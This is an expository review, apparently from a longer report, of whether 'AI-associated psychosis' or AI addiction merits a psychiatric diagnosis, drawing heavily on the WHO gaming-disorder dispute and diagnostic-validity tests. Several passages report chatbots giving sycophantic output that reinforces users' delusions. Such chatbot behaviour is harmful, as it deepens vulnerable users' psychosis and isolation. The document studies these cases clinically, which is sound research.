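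Clinics could also test whether reducing chatbot use prevents relapses. They would invite patients who are recovering from psychosis and use chatbots heavily, and randomly offer half of them help to cut back, in addition to their normal treatment. Raters who didn't know which patients had received the help would judge who had relapsed. If 30% of patients would normally relapse within a year and cutting back lowered this to 20%, the trial would need about 290 patients in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference, so several clinics would have to take part.

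If the patients who received help relapsed less often, that would be good evidence that heavy chatbot use worsens an existing illness. It wouldn't show that chatbots make healthy people psychotic. The clinics should also record patients' sleep, which might account for some of the benefit.

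## Expert committees and the dispute over gaming disorder

A trial that prevented relapses would not settle whether AI-associated psychosis or AI addiction should have its own diagnosis. The committees that write the DSM and the ICD decide that. They faced a similar choice over video games, and in 2019 the WHO made gaming disorder an official diagnosis despite objections from dozens of researchers.

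### From arcades to the diagnostic manuals

Commercial video games appeared in the early 1970s, and within about ten years clinicians were describing people harmed by playing too much. *Gaming disorder in the ICD-11* (Musetti, Floros and colleagues, 2025) traces the first reports to Ross, Finestone and Lavin (1982). *Overview of systematic reviews and meta-analyses on problematic video game use* (Nagata, Helmer and colleagues, 2026) begins instead with "Junk-Time Junkies", a 1983 article in a school counselling journal. In the 1990s researchers adapted the DSM's criteria for pathological gambling to games, as Kimberly Young did for the internet.

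Before the DSM-5 came out, an expert group reviewed more than 250 articles on gaming, according to Darvesh and colleagues. In 2013 the American Psychiatric Association listed internet gaming disorder as a condition for further study. Nancy Petry and Charles O'Brien, who had both worked on the entry, then explained that before it could become a full diagnosis, researchers would have to identify its defining features, show that the criteria worked reliably in different cultures, measure how common it was in representative samples, and study its causes and biology.

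The WHO moved faster. From 2014 it held yearly meetings in Tokyo, Seoul, Hong Kong and Istanbul, with 66 experts from 25 countries. By 2015, according to Musetti and colleagues, gaming disorder was in the public draft of ICD-11. Vladimir Poznyak, who coordinated the work at the WHO, says in GamesIndustry.biz's *WHO expert defends gaming disorder listing* that it ran no new studies. The experts relied on published research, WHO-commissioned literature reviews, clinical records and the rising demand for treatment. The ICD has no section for provisional diagnoses, so the experts had to include gaming disorder as a full diagnosis or leave it out.

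The World Health Assembly adopted ICD-11 on 25 May 2019, and it took effect on 1 January 2022.

### Any five of nine, or all three

The two manuals define the problem differently.

| | DSM-5: internet gaming disorder | ICD-11: gaming disorder |
|---|---|---|
| Status | Condition for further study | Official diagnosis |
| Symptoms needed | Any five of nine | All three |
| Failed attempts to control gaming | One of the nine | Required, as impaired control |
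| Loss of other interests | One of the nine | Required, as gaming taking priority |
| Continuing despite problems | One of the nine | Required |
| Preoccupation, withdrawal, tolerance, deceiving others, escaping a low mood | Five of the nine | Not included |
| Losing or risking a relationship, job or education | One of the nine | Part of the impairment requirement |
| Overall harm | Significant impairment or distress | Significant impairment |
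| Duration | 12 months | Usually 12 months, less in severe cases |

A patient can satisfy the DSM-5 list with any of 256 combinations of five or more symptoms, and two patients with five each may share only one symptom. Nagata and colleagues reply that many other DSM diagnoses allow similar variety.

The treatment of functional impairment matters more. Both DSM-5 and ICD-11 require some harm, but a survey that only counts DSM-5's nine symptoms can classify a happy, enthusiastic player as disordered, as Young's eight questions could. Such a survey could include a student who has five of the symptoms but gets good marks and sees his friends every day. Under ICD-11, he would qualify only if he had lost control of his gaming, put it before other activities, continued despite harm and suffered significant impairment.

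That protection depends on the exact wording. The text the WHO defended in 2018 required significant impairment, but Musetti and colleagues describe the requirement as significant distress or impairment. If distress is enough, a teenager who is miserable because his parents limit his gaming comes closer to qualifying for the diagnosis.

### The November 2016 letter

On 9 November 2016, 26 scholars wrote to the WHO asking it to take gaming disorder out of the draft of ICD-11. They published the letter as *Scholars’ open debate paper on the World Health Organization ICD-11 Gaming Disorder* (Aarseth, Bean and colleagues, 2017). They accepted that some gamers have serious problems, but not that these problems amounted to a new disorder.

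The letter's signatories considered the research too weak because few studies had examined patients, those that did were small, and mischievous answers had inflated survey estimates. They also objected that the criteria came from substance use and gambling, and so would label many keen but healthy players as disordered. Researchers also disagreed about the symptoms. Twenty-eight of them, including several signatories, had recently reported in *Addiction* that there was no consensus on the DSM-5 criteria.

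Aarseth and colleagues then predicted three kinds of harm. Doctors would diagnose and treat many healthy people, especially children. Researchers would take the disorder as proven and produce more questionnaires for it instead of asking where normal play ends. Finally, millions of healthy players would face stigma, and some parents would use the diagnosis to restrict their children or send them to military-style camps, as some parents in China already did.

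Ten commentaries followed, most in favour of the WHO's proposal. In *Problematic gaming exists and is an example of disordered gaming*, Griffiths, Kuss and colleagues (2017) pointed out how often the letter's predictions contained "might", "may" or "potentially", even though the letter's conclusion was that a diagnosis "will cause significantly more harm than good". The criticism was fair, because the letter contained almost no evidence about what happens to healthy people after a new diagnosis appears. Griffiths had also led the *Addiction* paper, and he and his colleagues explained that it had examined the wording of individual criteria and had not rejected the idea of a disorder.

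### Can impairment prevent overdiagnosis?

In *Functional impairment matters in the screening and diagnosis of gaming disorder*, Billieux, King and colleagues (2017) answered the warning about healthy players. They argued that because ICD-11 refers explicitly to functional impairment caused by gaming, a doctor who follows it can't diagnose someone merely for playing a lot. They also thought misinformation was more likely than a clear definition to cause a moral panic.

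This is a good answer for the student with five symptoms and good marks. It is less helpful for a student who plays for ten hours a day and is failing his course. He is clearly impaired, but the doctor still has to decide whether gaming is the cause. He may be playing because he is depressed, and the depression may be why he is failing. Van Rooij, Ferguson and colleagues (2018) made this objection in *A weak scientific basis for gaming disorder*, written in reply to the commentaries. They argued that someone can play intensively and be seriously impaired without the gaming having caused the impairment. An impairment rule excludes people who are well, but it doesn't separate people whom gaming has harmed from people who are ill for another reason.

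Griffiths and colleagues had asked how gaming could be problematic and yet not disordered. Van Rooij and colleagues answered that many problems, such as stress at work, are not disorders, and that people who have lost a relative can for a time resemble patients with severe depression. These examples show that a problem isn't always a disorder, but they don't settle whether a man who has played for 18 hours a day for two years has one.

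Griffiths and colleagues also believed that researchers had now met Petry and O'Brien's conditions. They counted at least seven nationally representative surveys and more than 30 brain-imaging studies suggesting that gaming addiction resembled drug addiction. But a representative sample can't make up for a poor questionnaire, and a brain scan taken after years of heavy play can't show whether a difference in the brain came before the gaming or resulted from it.

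### Two appeals to caution

Van Rooij and colleagues asked the WHO to "err on the side of caution" and postpone the diagnosis. They thought its supporters had to prove their case, and that much of the evidence was less extensive than it looked. Researchers had published at least 19 papers from a single survey of schoolchildren in Singapore, often without making clear that they used the same data, so anyone counting papers would have counted that survey at least 19 times.

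They also doubted that gaming deserved to be singled out. They searched a psychology database and found 149 articles on video game addiction, compared with 229 on food addiction and 117 on sex addiction. Article counts are a crude measure, because a well-studied condition may turn out not to exist. But these counts show that the volume of research alone can't explain why gaming received a new diagnosis.

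In *Including gaming disorder in the ICD-11* (July 2018), Rumpf, Achab and colleagues drew the opposite conclusion from the uncertainty. They cited the precautionary principle, under which health authorities should not wait for certainty before acting to prevent harm. They reasoned that leaving out binge eating disorder might spare some people who eat a lot from stigma, but would harm patients with a dangerous illness. In their view, leaving out gaming disorder would likewise obstruct treatment for people who needed it.

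Both choices carried a risk, so caution didn't favour either position. If the WHO waited to list gaming disorder, insurers might refuse to pay for care and doctors might not learn to recognise the problem. If it listed the disorder, doctors might treat healthy children or overlook depression. The choice depended on the size of each risk, which neither side had measured.

Rumpf and colleagues did have figures on demand. Germany had four times as many specialised services for internet-related disorders in 2015 as in 2008. According to unpublished figures, gaming-related demand at Geneva University Hospitals had doubled in five years, and one Hong Kong treatment provider's caseload rose by more than 60% between 2015 and 2016. Humphreys (2019), in *Sharpening the focus on gaming disorder*, adds that Japan went from one internet addiction programme in 2011 to 84 in 2019. A 22-year-old patient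 in Geneva had refused to leave his room, played for 18 hours a day and developed blood clots in his legs.

These figures show that families were asking for help, though publicity and new clinics may explain part of the rise. They also weaken the case for a diagnosis, because all this growth came before ICD-11 took effect. Van Rooij and colleagues had argued that people could get help without a diagnosis, as bereaved people do. Rumpf and colleagues called this unrealistic, and they were probably right about patients who depend on insurance. But specialised clinics spread in Germany and Japan without an ICD entry.

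### Who had a stake in the decision

The games industry opposed the diagnosis from the start. The Entertainment Software Association, which represents American games companies, said the listing "recklessly trivialises real mental health issues" (GamesIndustry.biz, *WHO there is increasing and well documented evidence of gaming disorder*). In March 2018 it publicised the paper by van Rooij and colleagues and demanded that the WHO halt its plans (Intellectual Property Watch, *Video Gaming Industry Issues Attack On WHO’s Proposed Gaming Disorder Classification*, 2018). Trade bodies also met the WHO to contest the listing (MCV, *Games industry meets WHO to challenge 'gaming disorder' claims*).

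The association went further than the researchers it relied on. Musetti and colleagues quote its claim that "common sense and objective research prove video games are not addictive". Van Rooij and colleagues had written that some people's gaming was related to problems in their lives and that there might later be a case for a diagnosis. A journalist who read only the association's statement could easily have thought that research had disproved gaming addiction, rather than not yet proven it.

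Rumpf and colleagues feared that the critics' arguments would help the games industry as sympathetic arguments had once helped tobacco companies. But documents from American lawsuits exposed what the tobacco industry had done, and Rumpf and colleagues had no comparable evidence against games companies or the critics. Aarseth and colleagues stated that they had no ties to any media industry and received no money from one. An industry's enthusiasm for a paper is a reason to check who paid for it, but if nobody with a stake did, the arguments have to be judged on their merits.

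The WHO's supporters also had interests, which they disclosed in detail. None of the 54 researchers who signed the paper by Rumpf and colleagues reported funding from the games industry. But their disclosure lists 37 as members of a WHO advisory group on gaming disorder, and 23 as involved in treating gaming disorder or other addictions. Many were therefore defending a decision they had helped to make, and some worked in services that could gain patients and funding from it.

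Rumpf and colleagues also observed that most critics worked in fields such as media psychology and game design, while most supporters were clinicians, and they took this as a reason to trust the supporters. But deciding where a disorder begins requires knowledge of both patients in serious trouble and enthusiastic players who are doing well. Clinicians know the patients better, but they rarely meet the players who are doing well, whom media researchers study all the time.

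The WHO had conflict-of-interest rules for its expert meetings and deliberately did not consult the games industry. Poznyak said the aim was to keep out anyone with a commercial stake in the result. This was sensible, but games companies held the best data on how people play, and a committee can demand a company's data without giving the company a vote. Andrew Przybylski of the University of Oxford, one of the critics, told GamesIndustry.biz that researchers needed those data and should work with the companies to get them.

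Poznyak said that the WHO's experts had been unanimous, but that this did not mean all researchers agreed. The WHO had also chosen the experts, which makes their unanimity less impressive. A researcher interviewed in The Psychologist, the magazine of the British Psychological Society, complained that no chain of evidence linked the studies to the decision. The WHO had published a report of its first meeting, but outsiders could not see how the experts had weighed the studies against each other.

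### The alleged pressure from Asian governments

In 2016 Geoffrey Reed, the senior project officer for ICD-11, emailed another psychologist that the WHO was "under enormous pressure, especially from Asian countries" to include the diagnosis. When UnHerd, the online magazine that reported the email, asked the WHO about it, the WHO declined to comment at short notice. Poznyak later denied a different allegation, that moral panic or media reports had influenced the process.

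Reed was well placed to know, so the email is good evidence that somebody was pressing the WHO, but it doesn't show that the pressure changed the result. Three of the four cities that hosted the early meetings were in East Asia, which fits the allegation, but Japan, South Korea and China also had many of the clinics and patients. Supporters of the diagnosis openly acknowledged that governments were interested. *Gaming disorder* (2017), a paper by John Saunders and other researchers linked to the WHO's work, describes governments worldwide as wanting action on the effects of online gaming.

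Any lobbying happened mostly in private. When the WHO's Executive Board discussed the ICD revision, the United States was the only member state to mention gaming disorder directly, and called its inclusion "premature", according to Health Policy Watch's *Including Gaming Disorder In Official WHO Classification Receives Civil Society Support*. Civil society groups at the meeting supported the diagnosis.

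A government may press for a diagnosis because its hospitals are full of patients or its voters are worried about teenagers. Only published minutes with the evidence and the reasons for the decision would let an outsider judge whether the experts would have reached the same conclusion without the pressure.

### Illness or coping?

The central scientific dispute was whether heavy gaming causes people's problems or is their way of coping with other problems. Christopher Ferguson, who had signed both critical papers, later tested this with colleagues, using data on 3,034 adolescents in Singapore. They used a structural equation model, which tests how well a proposed set of causal links fits the correlations in the data. According to Musetti and colleagues, Ferguson's team concluded that symptoms of problem gaming were better understood as a consequence of other disorders, especially mood disorders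 and attention-deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD).

These were almost certainly the same Singapore schoolchildren whose data had already been used in at least 19 publications. Douglas Gentile and colleagues, who followed 3,034 of them for two years, had reported in 2011 that depression, anxiety and poor school results seemed to be outcomes of problem gaming. Gentile later signed the paper by Rumpf and colleagues. So one of the critics and one of the supporters had drawn nearly opposite conclusions from what appears to be the same survey. The results of this kind of model depend on what researchers assume about the possible causes, and the data could not show which assumptions were right.

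Rumpf and colleagues thought the dispute rested on a false choice between gaming as a way of coping and gaming as a disorder. A man with post-traumatic stress disorder may start drinking to cope and later become dependent on alcohol. He then has two disorders, and doctors may have to treat the drinking first. The DSM began to treat substance-use disorders as conditions in their own right only in 1980. By this reasoning, gaming that begins as a way of coping could also develop into a separate disorder. That is possible, but an analogy with alcohol can't show that it happens.

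A trial could test whether problem gaming needs its own diagnosis by recruiting people who are depressed and can't control their gaming, then randomly assigning them to treatment for the depression or for the gaming. If treating the depression also ended most of the gaming problems, a separate diagnosis would add little. If the gaming problems continued after the depression lifted, the case for a separate diagnosis would be much stronger. Van Rooij and colleagues proposed that clinicians treat underlying problems first and see whether the gaming problems eased.

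Without such a trial, evidence from the same patients can support either view. *The recognition of gaming disorder in China* (Shao, Chen and colleagues, 2021) describes 223 patients at an addiction clinic who met both the DSM-5 and ICD-11 criteria. They played an average of 13 hours a day, and only 14% were still in school. Psychiatrists had first diagnosed most of them with a mood disorder, and only three had ever been diagnosed with internet overuse.

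Shao and colleagues concluded that earlier psychiatrists had missed the patients' gaming disorder. Their study excluded anyone with another primary psychiatric illness, so they regarded the previous diagnoses as mistakes. A critic could reply that 61% of the patients had at some point been diagnosed with bipolar disorder, and that one psychiatrist at an addiction clinic had overruled all the others. The records can't show who was right, and a hospital deciding whether a patient had "AI addiction" or depression would have the same problem.

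### How well the criteria have held up

After the dispute, Castro-Calvo and colleagues asked an international group of experts which criteria for gaming disorder were useful. They used the Delphi method, in which a panel rates each item, sees how the others voted, and then rates it again. According to Musetti and colleagues, the panel agreed on the validity of every ICD-11 criterion except loss of interest in other activities, which many healthy people also show when they find a new hobby.

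The panel favoured the ICD-11 definition, but its verdict is only opinion, and specialists who trained on the same textbooks can agree and be wrong. A better test is whether the criteria separate people who are unwell from enthusiasts. The DSM-5 criteria have not always done this well. Deleuze, Nuyens and colleagues (2017) found that known risk factors for addiction did not distinguish healthy gamers from gamers who meet those criteria. Musetti and colleagues add that two of the criteria, deceiving others and playing to escape a low mood, are also common among highly engaged players who are not addicted.

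A diagnosis should also last long enough to be worth making. Musetti and colleagues report that when Hong and colleagues re-examined participants after a year, 60.4% of those with a diagnosis no longer had the same one. Loss of interest and loss of control were the least stable criteria. The overall rate of gaming disorder had not changed much, so new cases must have roughly replaced those that disappeared.

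Some of these people may have recovered, since a real illness can be short. Others may have been close to the threshold, where one different answer changes the result. Hong and colleagues note that many of their participants had mild problems. But ICD-11 normally requires 12 months of symptoms in order to exclude passing phases. If most diagnoses change within a year, a doctor should be slow to tell a family that their son has a lasting addiction.

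*Who seeks treatment for gaming* (2025) supported the emphasis on impairment. Patients reported relatively few symptoms of gaming disorder and little distress, but substantial damage to their everyday lives, so a symptom questionnaire could have missed them. The researchers suggest that gaming reduced the patients' distress by helping them avoid their problems, while it crowded out school, work and friendships. If so, both sides were partly right, because gaming can be a way of coping and still do harm.

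### Which predictions came true

Aarseth and colleagues came closest to being right about research. In *Network analysis of additional clinical features of (Internet) gaming disorder*, Martončik, Adamkovič and Ropovik (2024) wrote that there were dozens of questionnaires for gaming disorder and that it remained unclear how their scores related to functional impairment. In 2022 Karhulahti, Adamkovič and colleagues reported evidence that different questionnaires measured different things. But the questionnaires began to multiply with the DSM-5 entry of 2013, so the WHO didn't start the trend. Researchers, including these two groups, also kept questioning the diagnosis.

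Griffiths and colleagues had predicted the opposite, that an official framework would help researchers agree on symptoms and how to measure them. That hasn't happened yet. In 2026, Nagata and colleagues, who reviewed 51 earlier reviews, still described the lack of agreement on definitions and measurement as a major challenge. The WHO was still working with researchers on a standard diagnostic interview when Musetti and colleagues published in late 2025.

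Supporters of the diagnosis also expected it to improve treatment. Cognitive behavioural therapy now has the best evidence of any treatment for gaming problems, but Nagata and colleagues rate the certainty of the evidence they reviewed as low to moderate and call for more randomised trials. Even if the therapy works, that doesn't show that the diagnosis helped patients get it. To find out, researchers would have to compare waiting times, insurance payments and recovery in countries that adopted ICD-11 early with those in countries that adopted it late.

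The warning about overdiagnosis is largely untested. Nagata and colleagues put the share of adolescents and young adults with gaming disorder at 6–10%, at least twice the roughly 3% that Stevens and colleagues found across all ages. Young people may well have more problems, but questionnaires that misclassified healthy players would also produce figures this high. Aarseth and colleagues, however, had predicted that doctors would make the same mistake, and a survey can't show whether they do. Nor can a study like that of Shao and colleagues, which started with people who met the criteria and so could find only missed cases. To test the prediction, researchers would need to have independent clinicians re-examine patients whom ordinary doctors had diagnosed.

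Doctors have also had little time to overuse the diagnosis. ICD-11 took effect only in 2022, and countries introduce it at their own pace. Until a country does, its hospitals keep using codes that don't include gaming disorder.

The predictions about stigma are even harder to judge. Researchers would need to have asked parents, teachers and employers the same questions about ordinary gamers before and after 2019. Some of the harm that the critics feared happened before there was any official diagnosis. Chinese camps were abusing teenagers, and South Korea had barred children from playing online between midnight and 6 a.m., a law that van Rooij and colleagues say had little benefit. So public alarm can lead to bad treatment or policy even without an official diagnosis. We still don't know whether a diagnosis makes this more likely, as van Rooij and colleagues feared, or less likely, as Billieux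 and colleagues hoped.

Aarseth and colleagues also warned that the WHO would make it easier to introduce diagnoses for other pastimes. In 2026 Sanders, Stevens and colleagues, in *Should gaming disorder include non-digital gaming activities*, considered whether the diagnosis should extend to collectible card games and tabletop games. This discussion among researchers did not expand the manual, but it shows how easily people can extend a category to similar activities once it exists.

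The American Psychiatric Association has not followed the WHO. O'Brien told Humphreys in 2019 that the status of internet gaming disorder was under review. According to *Internet Gaming Addiction in Children and Adolescents*, the disorder was still a condition for further study in July 2026, 13 years after it entered the DSM.

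## From a series of cases to a diagnostic category

Gaming disorder became an official diagnosis nearly 40 years after the first clinical reports. Reports of AI-associated psychosis date only from 2025, yet psychiatrists are already debating whether it needs a diagnosis of its own. A new diagnosis can emerge because evidence shows that a group of patients share a distinct illness, or because a growing number of clinics, researchers and patients use the same name. The two usually happen together, so it is hard to tell how much of a diagnosis rests on evidence.

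### Five tests from 1970

Eli Robins and Samuel Guze, psychiatrists at Washington University in St. Louis, wanted diagnoses to depend less on the opinions of eminent doctors. Robins and Guze (1970), in *Establishment of Diagnostic Validity in Psychiatric Illness*, proposed five kinds of evidence:

1. Clinical description: patients have recognisably similar symptoms, and often a typical age or trigger.
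2. Laboratory studies: psychological tests, scans or post-mortem findings distinguish them from other people.
3. Separation from other disorders: explicit rules exclude patients who have something else.
4. Follow-up: patients' illnesses take a similar course, and few patients later turn out to have a different disorder.
5. Family studies: patients' relatives have the same illness more often than other people do.

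Robins and Guze tried out their tests on schizophrenia. Follow-up and family studies separated patients who recovered well from those who stayed ill. The relatives of those who recovered tended to have mood disorders, not schizophrenia. Robins and Guze concluded that these patients had a different illness, not a mild form of schizophrenia. A case series that described only symptoms would have put both groups together.

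The tests became very influential. Aboraya, France and colleagues still used them to measure psychiatry's progress 35 years later, in *The Validity of Psychiatric Diagnosis Revisited* (2005).

### Valid or merely useful

Kendell and Jablensky (2003), in *Distinguishing Between the Validity and Utility of Psychiatric Diagnoses*, argue that a diagnosis based on symptoms is valid only if a natural boundary separates it from other disorders. At such a boundary there is a "zone of rarity", meaning that few people have an in-between mixture of symptoms. They found little evidence that most recognised mental disorders have such boundaries.

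A diagnosis without a natural boundary can still be useful if it helps a doctor predict what will happen to a patient or choose a treatment. High blood pressure shades into normal blood pressure, but doctors are right to diagnose it. Supporters of an AI-related diagnosis can fairly object to any test that depression would also fail. They would still have to show that the new diagnosis helps a doctor more than a diagnosis of "brief psychotic disorder" with a note about the chatbot would.

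The American Psychiatric Association asks that a proposed diagnosis meet the DSM's general definition of a mental disorder, have strong evidence of validity, and give consistent results when different clinicians use it. The diagnosis must also have substantial clinical value, overlap little with existing diagnoses, and do more good than harm, including the harm to healthy people it would wrongly label. If a proposal has enough evidence, the association posts it for public comment. The Board of Trustees makes the final decision based on a steering committee's recommendation.

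Prolonged grief disorder shows how much research it can take to establish a new diagnosis. DSM-5 listed a version of it for further study in 2013, and the 2022 revision made it a full diagnosis, after more than two decades of research. In 2005, Katherine Shear and colleagues reported that 51% of patients responded to a therapy designed for it, compared with 28% of those who received a standard therapy for depression. Nobody has comparable evidence for a treatment specific to AI-associated psychosis.

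In the first half of 2026, the American Psychiatric Association highlighted only one proposal for comment on its page for the *Diagnostic and Statistical Manual of Mental Disorders (DSM-5-TR)*, and it concerned the severity ratings for autism. Someone may have submitted a proposal about chatbots that never appeared there, since the association doesn't post those it considers too weak.

### How a name becomes an institution

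A diagnosis can also gain acceptance without passing any of these tests. Someone names a problem, and someone else writes a checklist for it. Researchers turn the checklist into a scale and use it to estimate prevalence. Clinics open, patients find one another, funders pay for studies, and insurers eventually need a code. Each step makes the next more likely. An official who sees a scale, three clinics and a patient group will naturally assume that someone has established what the condition is.

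AI addiction already has checklists, clinics, 12-step groups and at least four scales for ChatGPT alone. AI-associated psychosis has the Human Line Project and is starting to attract research funding. Au Yeung and colleagues mention OpenAI's research grants on AI and mental health, and a year-long commission that the British charity Mind launched in 2026. Neither condition has its own insurance code.

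A diagnosis adopted after advocacy may still be sound. Post-traumatic stress disorder entered the DSM in 1980 after Vietnam veterans and sympathetic psychiatrists had campaigned for it, and both the DSM and the ICD still include it.

### Hacking's looping effect

The philosopher Ian Hacking noticed that classifying people can change them. A patient who learns the name of her condition may start to behave, remember and describe herself differently. Experts then study the changed patients and revise their description of the condition, which then affects the next patients. Hacking called this the looping effect.

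His best-known example is multiple personality disorder, in which a person seems to have two or more separate identities. Before 1970 it was so rare that most psychiatrists never saw a case. In 1973 the bestseller *Sybil* described a woman with 16 personalities, which her psychiatrist traced to childhood abuse, and a television film followed. The disorder entered the DSM in 1980, and by 1986 one estimate put the number of patients in North America at 6,000.

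The symptoms changed too. According to Hacking, patients at first had two or three personalities, but within about a decade the average was 17. Therapists had learned to expect more personalities and looked for them, sometimes by hypnotizing patients. They also expected patients to recover memories of abuse, and patients did. Hacking didn't think the patients were faking. They were unhappy, and the diagnosis gave them a way to understand and express their unhappiness.

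Clinicians who treat the disorder, which the DSM renamed dissociative identity disorder in 1994, explain the rise differently. They say that once doctors knew what to ask, they found patients whom their colleagues had missed or misdiagnosed. That could explain why there were more patients, but it doesn't as easily explain why each patient had more personalities.

The philosopher Jonathan Tsou made a broader objection in 2007. Hacking had called classified people "moving targets", but Tsou argued that disorders such as schizophrenia and depression have biological regularities that keep them fairly stable. A label may change what a man believes about the voices he hears without making them stop. If Tsou is right, looping will be weak in some disorders and strong in others, and researchers have to find out how strong it is in a new condition.

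Au Yeung and colleagues suspect that looping could be strong for AI-associated psychosis, because the media cover it heavily and people may learn the label from a chatbot. A frightened user might ask ChatGPT whether he has "AI psychosis", receive a list of typical signs, and repeat them to his doctor. Researchers can use old chat logs to check whether the label produced the pattern. If users who had never heard the term were already having the same kinds of conversations in early 2025, it can't have.

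### The five tests applied to AI-associated psychosis

Some evidence supports a clinical description. Patients in the published accounts mostly have delusions, often grandiose, spiritual or romantic ones. Au Yeung and colleagues also see differences from schizophrenia. Some people with schizophrenia feel that an outside force controls them, whereas these users willingly let the chatbot make their decisions. These users also withdraw from other people but remain intensely sociable with the chatbot. Au Yeung and colleagues based this description partly on press reports and partly on their own clinical judgement, and they acknowledge that nobody has measured how often each feature occurs.

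Other researchers interpret the cases differently. Tong, Gong and Yao (2026), in *Psychosis in the Age of Large Language Models (LLMs)*, think the cases most resemble schizophrenia, because the delusions are often bizarre and disrupt people's lives. Nielsen and Osler (2026), in *Rethinking AI Psychosis*, suggest that many patients may have acute and transient psychotic disorder, an ICD diagnosis for episodes that begin suddenly and soon clear up. Both groups worked largely from the collection that Morrin and colleagues assembled, much of it from the press. Since these accounts have been matched to two different illnesses, they don't yet clearly describe a single one.

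Hospital diagnoses are just as mixed. *Characterizing Artificial Intelligence Psychosis in a Large Medical Setting* gives the main diagnosis of each of the 28 Vanderbilt patients. Eight had unspecified psychosis, the diagnosis that Pierre and colleagues report for Ms A. Seven had schizophrenia, seven had bipolar disorder with psychotic features, and three had brief psychotic disorder. Of the remaining three, one had depression with psychotic features, one had schizophreniform disorder, and one had drug-induced psychosis. None had delusional disorder, which Lehrer considered the closest fit.

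The lack of laboratory findings counts for little, because hardly any psychiatric diagnosis has a laboratory test. The American Psychiatric Association does want its next manual to incorporate biological markers, according to Science Media Centre Spain's *The roadmap for the new DSM, the ‘bible’ of psychiatry, unveiled*. A chat log can't serve as a laboratory finding, because it records what the patient and the chatbot wrote, not what was wrong with the patient. Results from psychological tests would count as evidence, however. For example, researchers could test whether these patients jump to conclusions on less evidence than other people with psychosis do.

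The Vanderbilt study is also a small test of whether the condition is separate from other disorders. The 28 patients did not differ significantly from the two comparison groups in past psychiatric admissions, medication or suicide attempts, though groups this small could hide a real difference. They were more often in a first episode than patients in either group, and younger than the patients who had delusions about AI without documented chatbot use (a median of 27.5 years against 36.5). But differences in age and stage of illness don't establish a new disorder, since schizophrenia, for example, is the same disorder in a first episode as in later ones.

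Strict exclusion rules would leave very few cases. Of the 28 patients, 25 had a history of psychiatric medication and 16 had been admitted to a psychiatric hospital before. The raters thought only three were previously healthy people in whom the chatbot had set off new symptoms. In *Machine Madness*, Caldwell and Ho labelled their patient with both AI psychosis and drug-induced psychosis, the kind of overlap that exclusion rules are supposed to resolve.

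Follow-up evidence comes from single patients, and their outcomes differed. Ms A relapsed, the Danish student was well after seven months, and the 13-year-old in London turned out to have bipolar disorder. In 2020 Benjamin Murrie and colleagues combined earlier follow-up studies of drug-induced psychosis and found that about a quarter of people with the diagnosis later developed schizophrenia. If the same were true of psychosis linked to chatbots, a doctor who blamed the chatbot and discharged the patient could miss the start of a long illness.

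Nobody has done a family study, which would compare how often schizophrenia and bipolar disorder occur among the parents and siblings of these patients, of other patients with psychosis, and of healthy people. If these patients' relatives had either illness no more often than healthy people's relatives, that would be some of the best available evidence that the patients have a different disorder.

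### Why "induced" asserts a cause

Many of the proposed names imply a cause that researchers haven't established. Tong and colleagues prefer "AI-induced psychosis" for its "greater etiological precision" (being more exact about the cause), but then explain that they don't mean "induced" causally. People who use the name rarely repeat such a disclaimer. Psychiatric News described the Vanderbilt patients as having "AI-induced psychosis", although the Vanderbilt team had written that its study design could not establish causation.

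Psychiatrists already use "induced" in a causal sense. To diagnose substance-induced psychotic disorder under the DSM, a doctor needs evidence that the symptoms began during or soon after intoxication, withdrawal or exposure to a medication, and that the substance can produce them. The doctor must also rule out an independent psychotic illness as the better explanation. No one has shown that chatbots can produce lasting psychosis in someone who would otherwise have stayed well. Nielsen and Osler compare the term to "job loss psychosis", which nobody would accept as a diagnosis even though losing a job can contribute to a breakdown.

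"AI psychosis" names a cause less directly, but it covers too much. Torous complains in the Harvard interview that people use it whenever AI is involved, which obscures the few patients whose psychosis a chatbot may have started. In the 2025 paper that introduced Psychosis-bench, Au Yeung and colleagues defined it to include the worsening of any psychiatric symptom after heavy chatbot use. Nielsen and Osler criticise this definition, under which an anxious woman who worried more and slept less would have AI psychosis even if she remained fully in touch with reality. By August 2026 Au Yeung and colleagues had limited the definition to psychotic symptoms and changed the term to "AI-associated psychosis".

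Some researchers keep the popular name "AI psychosis" but attach a warning. In *Delusional Experiences Emerging From AI Chatbot Interactions or “AI Psychosis”*, Hudon and Stip (2025) use it only as a description, not as a proposed diagnosis. James MacCabe, a psychosis researcher at King's College London, told *Wired* that "psychosis is a misnomer" and that "AI delusional disorder" would be better (quoted in O'Toole, 2025, *AI psychosis, AI delusional disorder*). That name fits the symptoms more closely, but "disorder" implies a distinct illness.

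Au Yeung and colleagues also mention the alternative "AI-associated delusions", which implies the least. It means only that a person has delusions and that AI was somehow involved. But it would exclude the minority of patients who mainly have other symptoms, so "AI-associated psychosis" is the better general term until researchers know more.

### The case for recognition, and the case against

In *An Echo Chamber of One*, Au Yeung and colleagues set out arguments for and against a new diagnosis but don't recommend one. They think a recognized diagnosis could improve detection, because a doctor who has a name for the pattern is more likely to ask about chatbots. It could also encourage treatments designed for these patients, such as therapy that teaches them to test a chatbot's claims against reality.

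Common criteria would help researchers as well. The Danish and Vanderbilt teams each devised their own categories, so nobody can simply add their totals. Au Yeung and colleagues also want regulators to track cases, as they track the side effects of medicines. In Britain, doctors and patients report side effects through the Yellow Card scheme, which could be adapted to take reports about chatbots.

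All this is possible without a new DSM entry. Researchers can agree on a working definition for their studies, and Au Yeung and colleagues suggest a Delphi panel of psychiatrists, AI researchers and people who have had such experiences. Doctors report rashes in patients who have taken a drug without first giving each drug's rash its own diagnosis, and they could report delusions after chatbot use the same way.

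Recognition might also put pressure on AI companies. Nielsen and Osler, who oppose the name "AI psychosis", concede that an alarming term may be one of the few tools the public has while regulation is weak. But the pressure began without a diagnosis. In December 2025 the National Association of Attorneys General, which represents the chief legal officers of the US states, told leading AI companies in a letter that "sycophantic and delusional" output endangered the public.

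An insurance code matters less here than for addiction, because a patient with psychosis already qualifies for a diagnosis and the hospital can bill for treatment.

The main danger of recognizing a new diagnosis is reification, or treating a label as proof that the thing it names exists. Patients whom doctors select by a set of criteria will resemble one another, and that resemblance can look like confirmation of the criteria. Existing diagnoses may also be enough, since psychiatrists routinely record bereavement, isolation or unemployment as contributing to an episode of psychosis and could record intensive chatbot use in the same way.

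A frightening label may keep people from seeking help. Nielsen and Osler worry that users who are strongly attached to a chatbot will hide the attachment from relatives and doctors for fear of being thought psychotic. A diagnosis centred on psychosis could also distract from other harms, which outnumbered worsening delusions in the Danish records.

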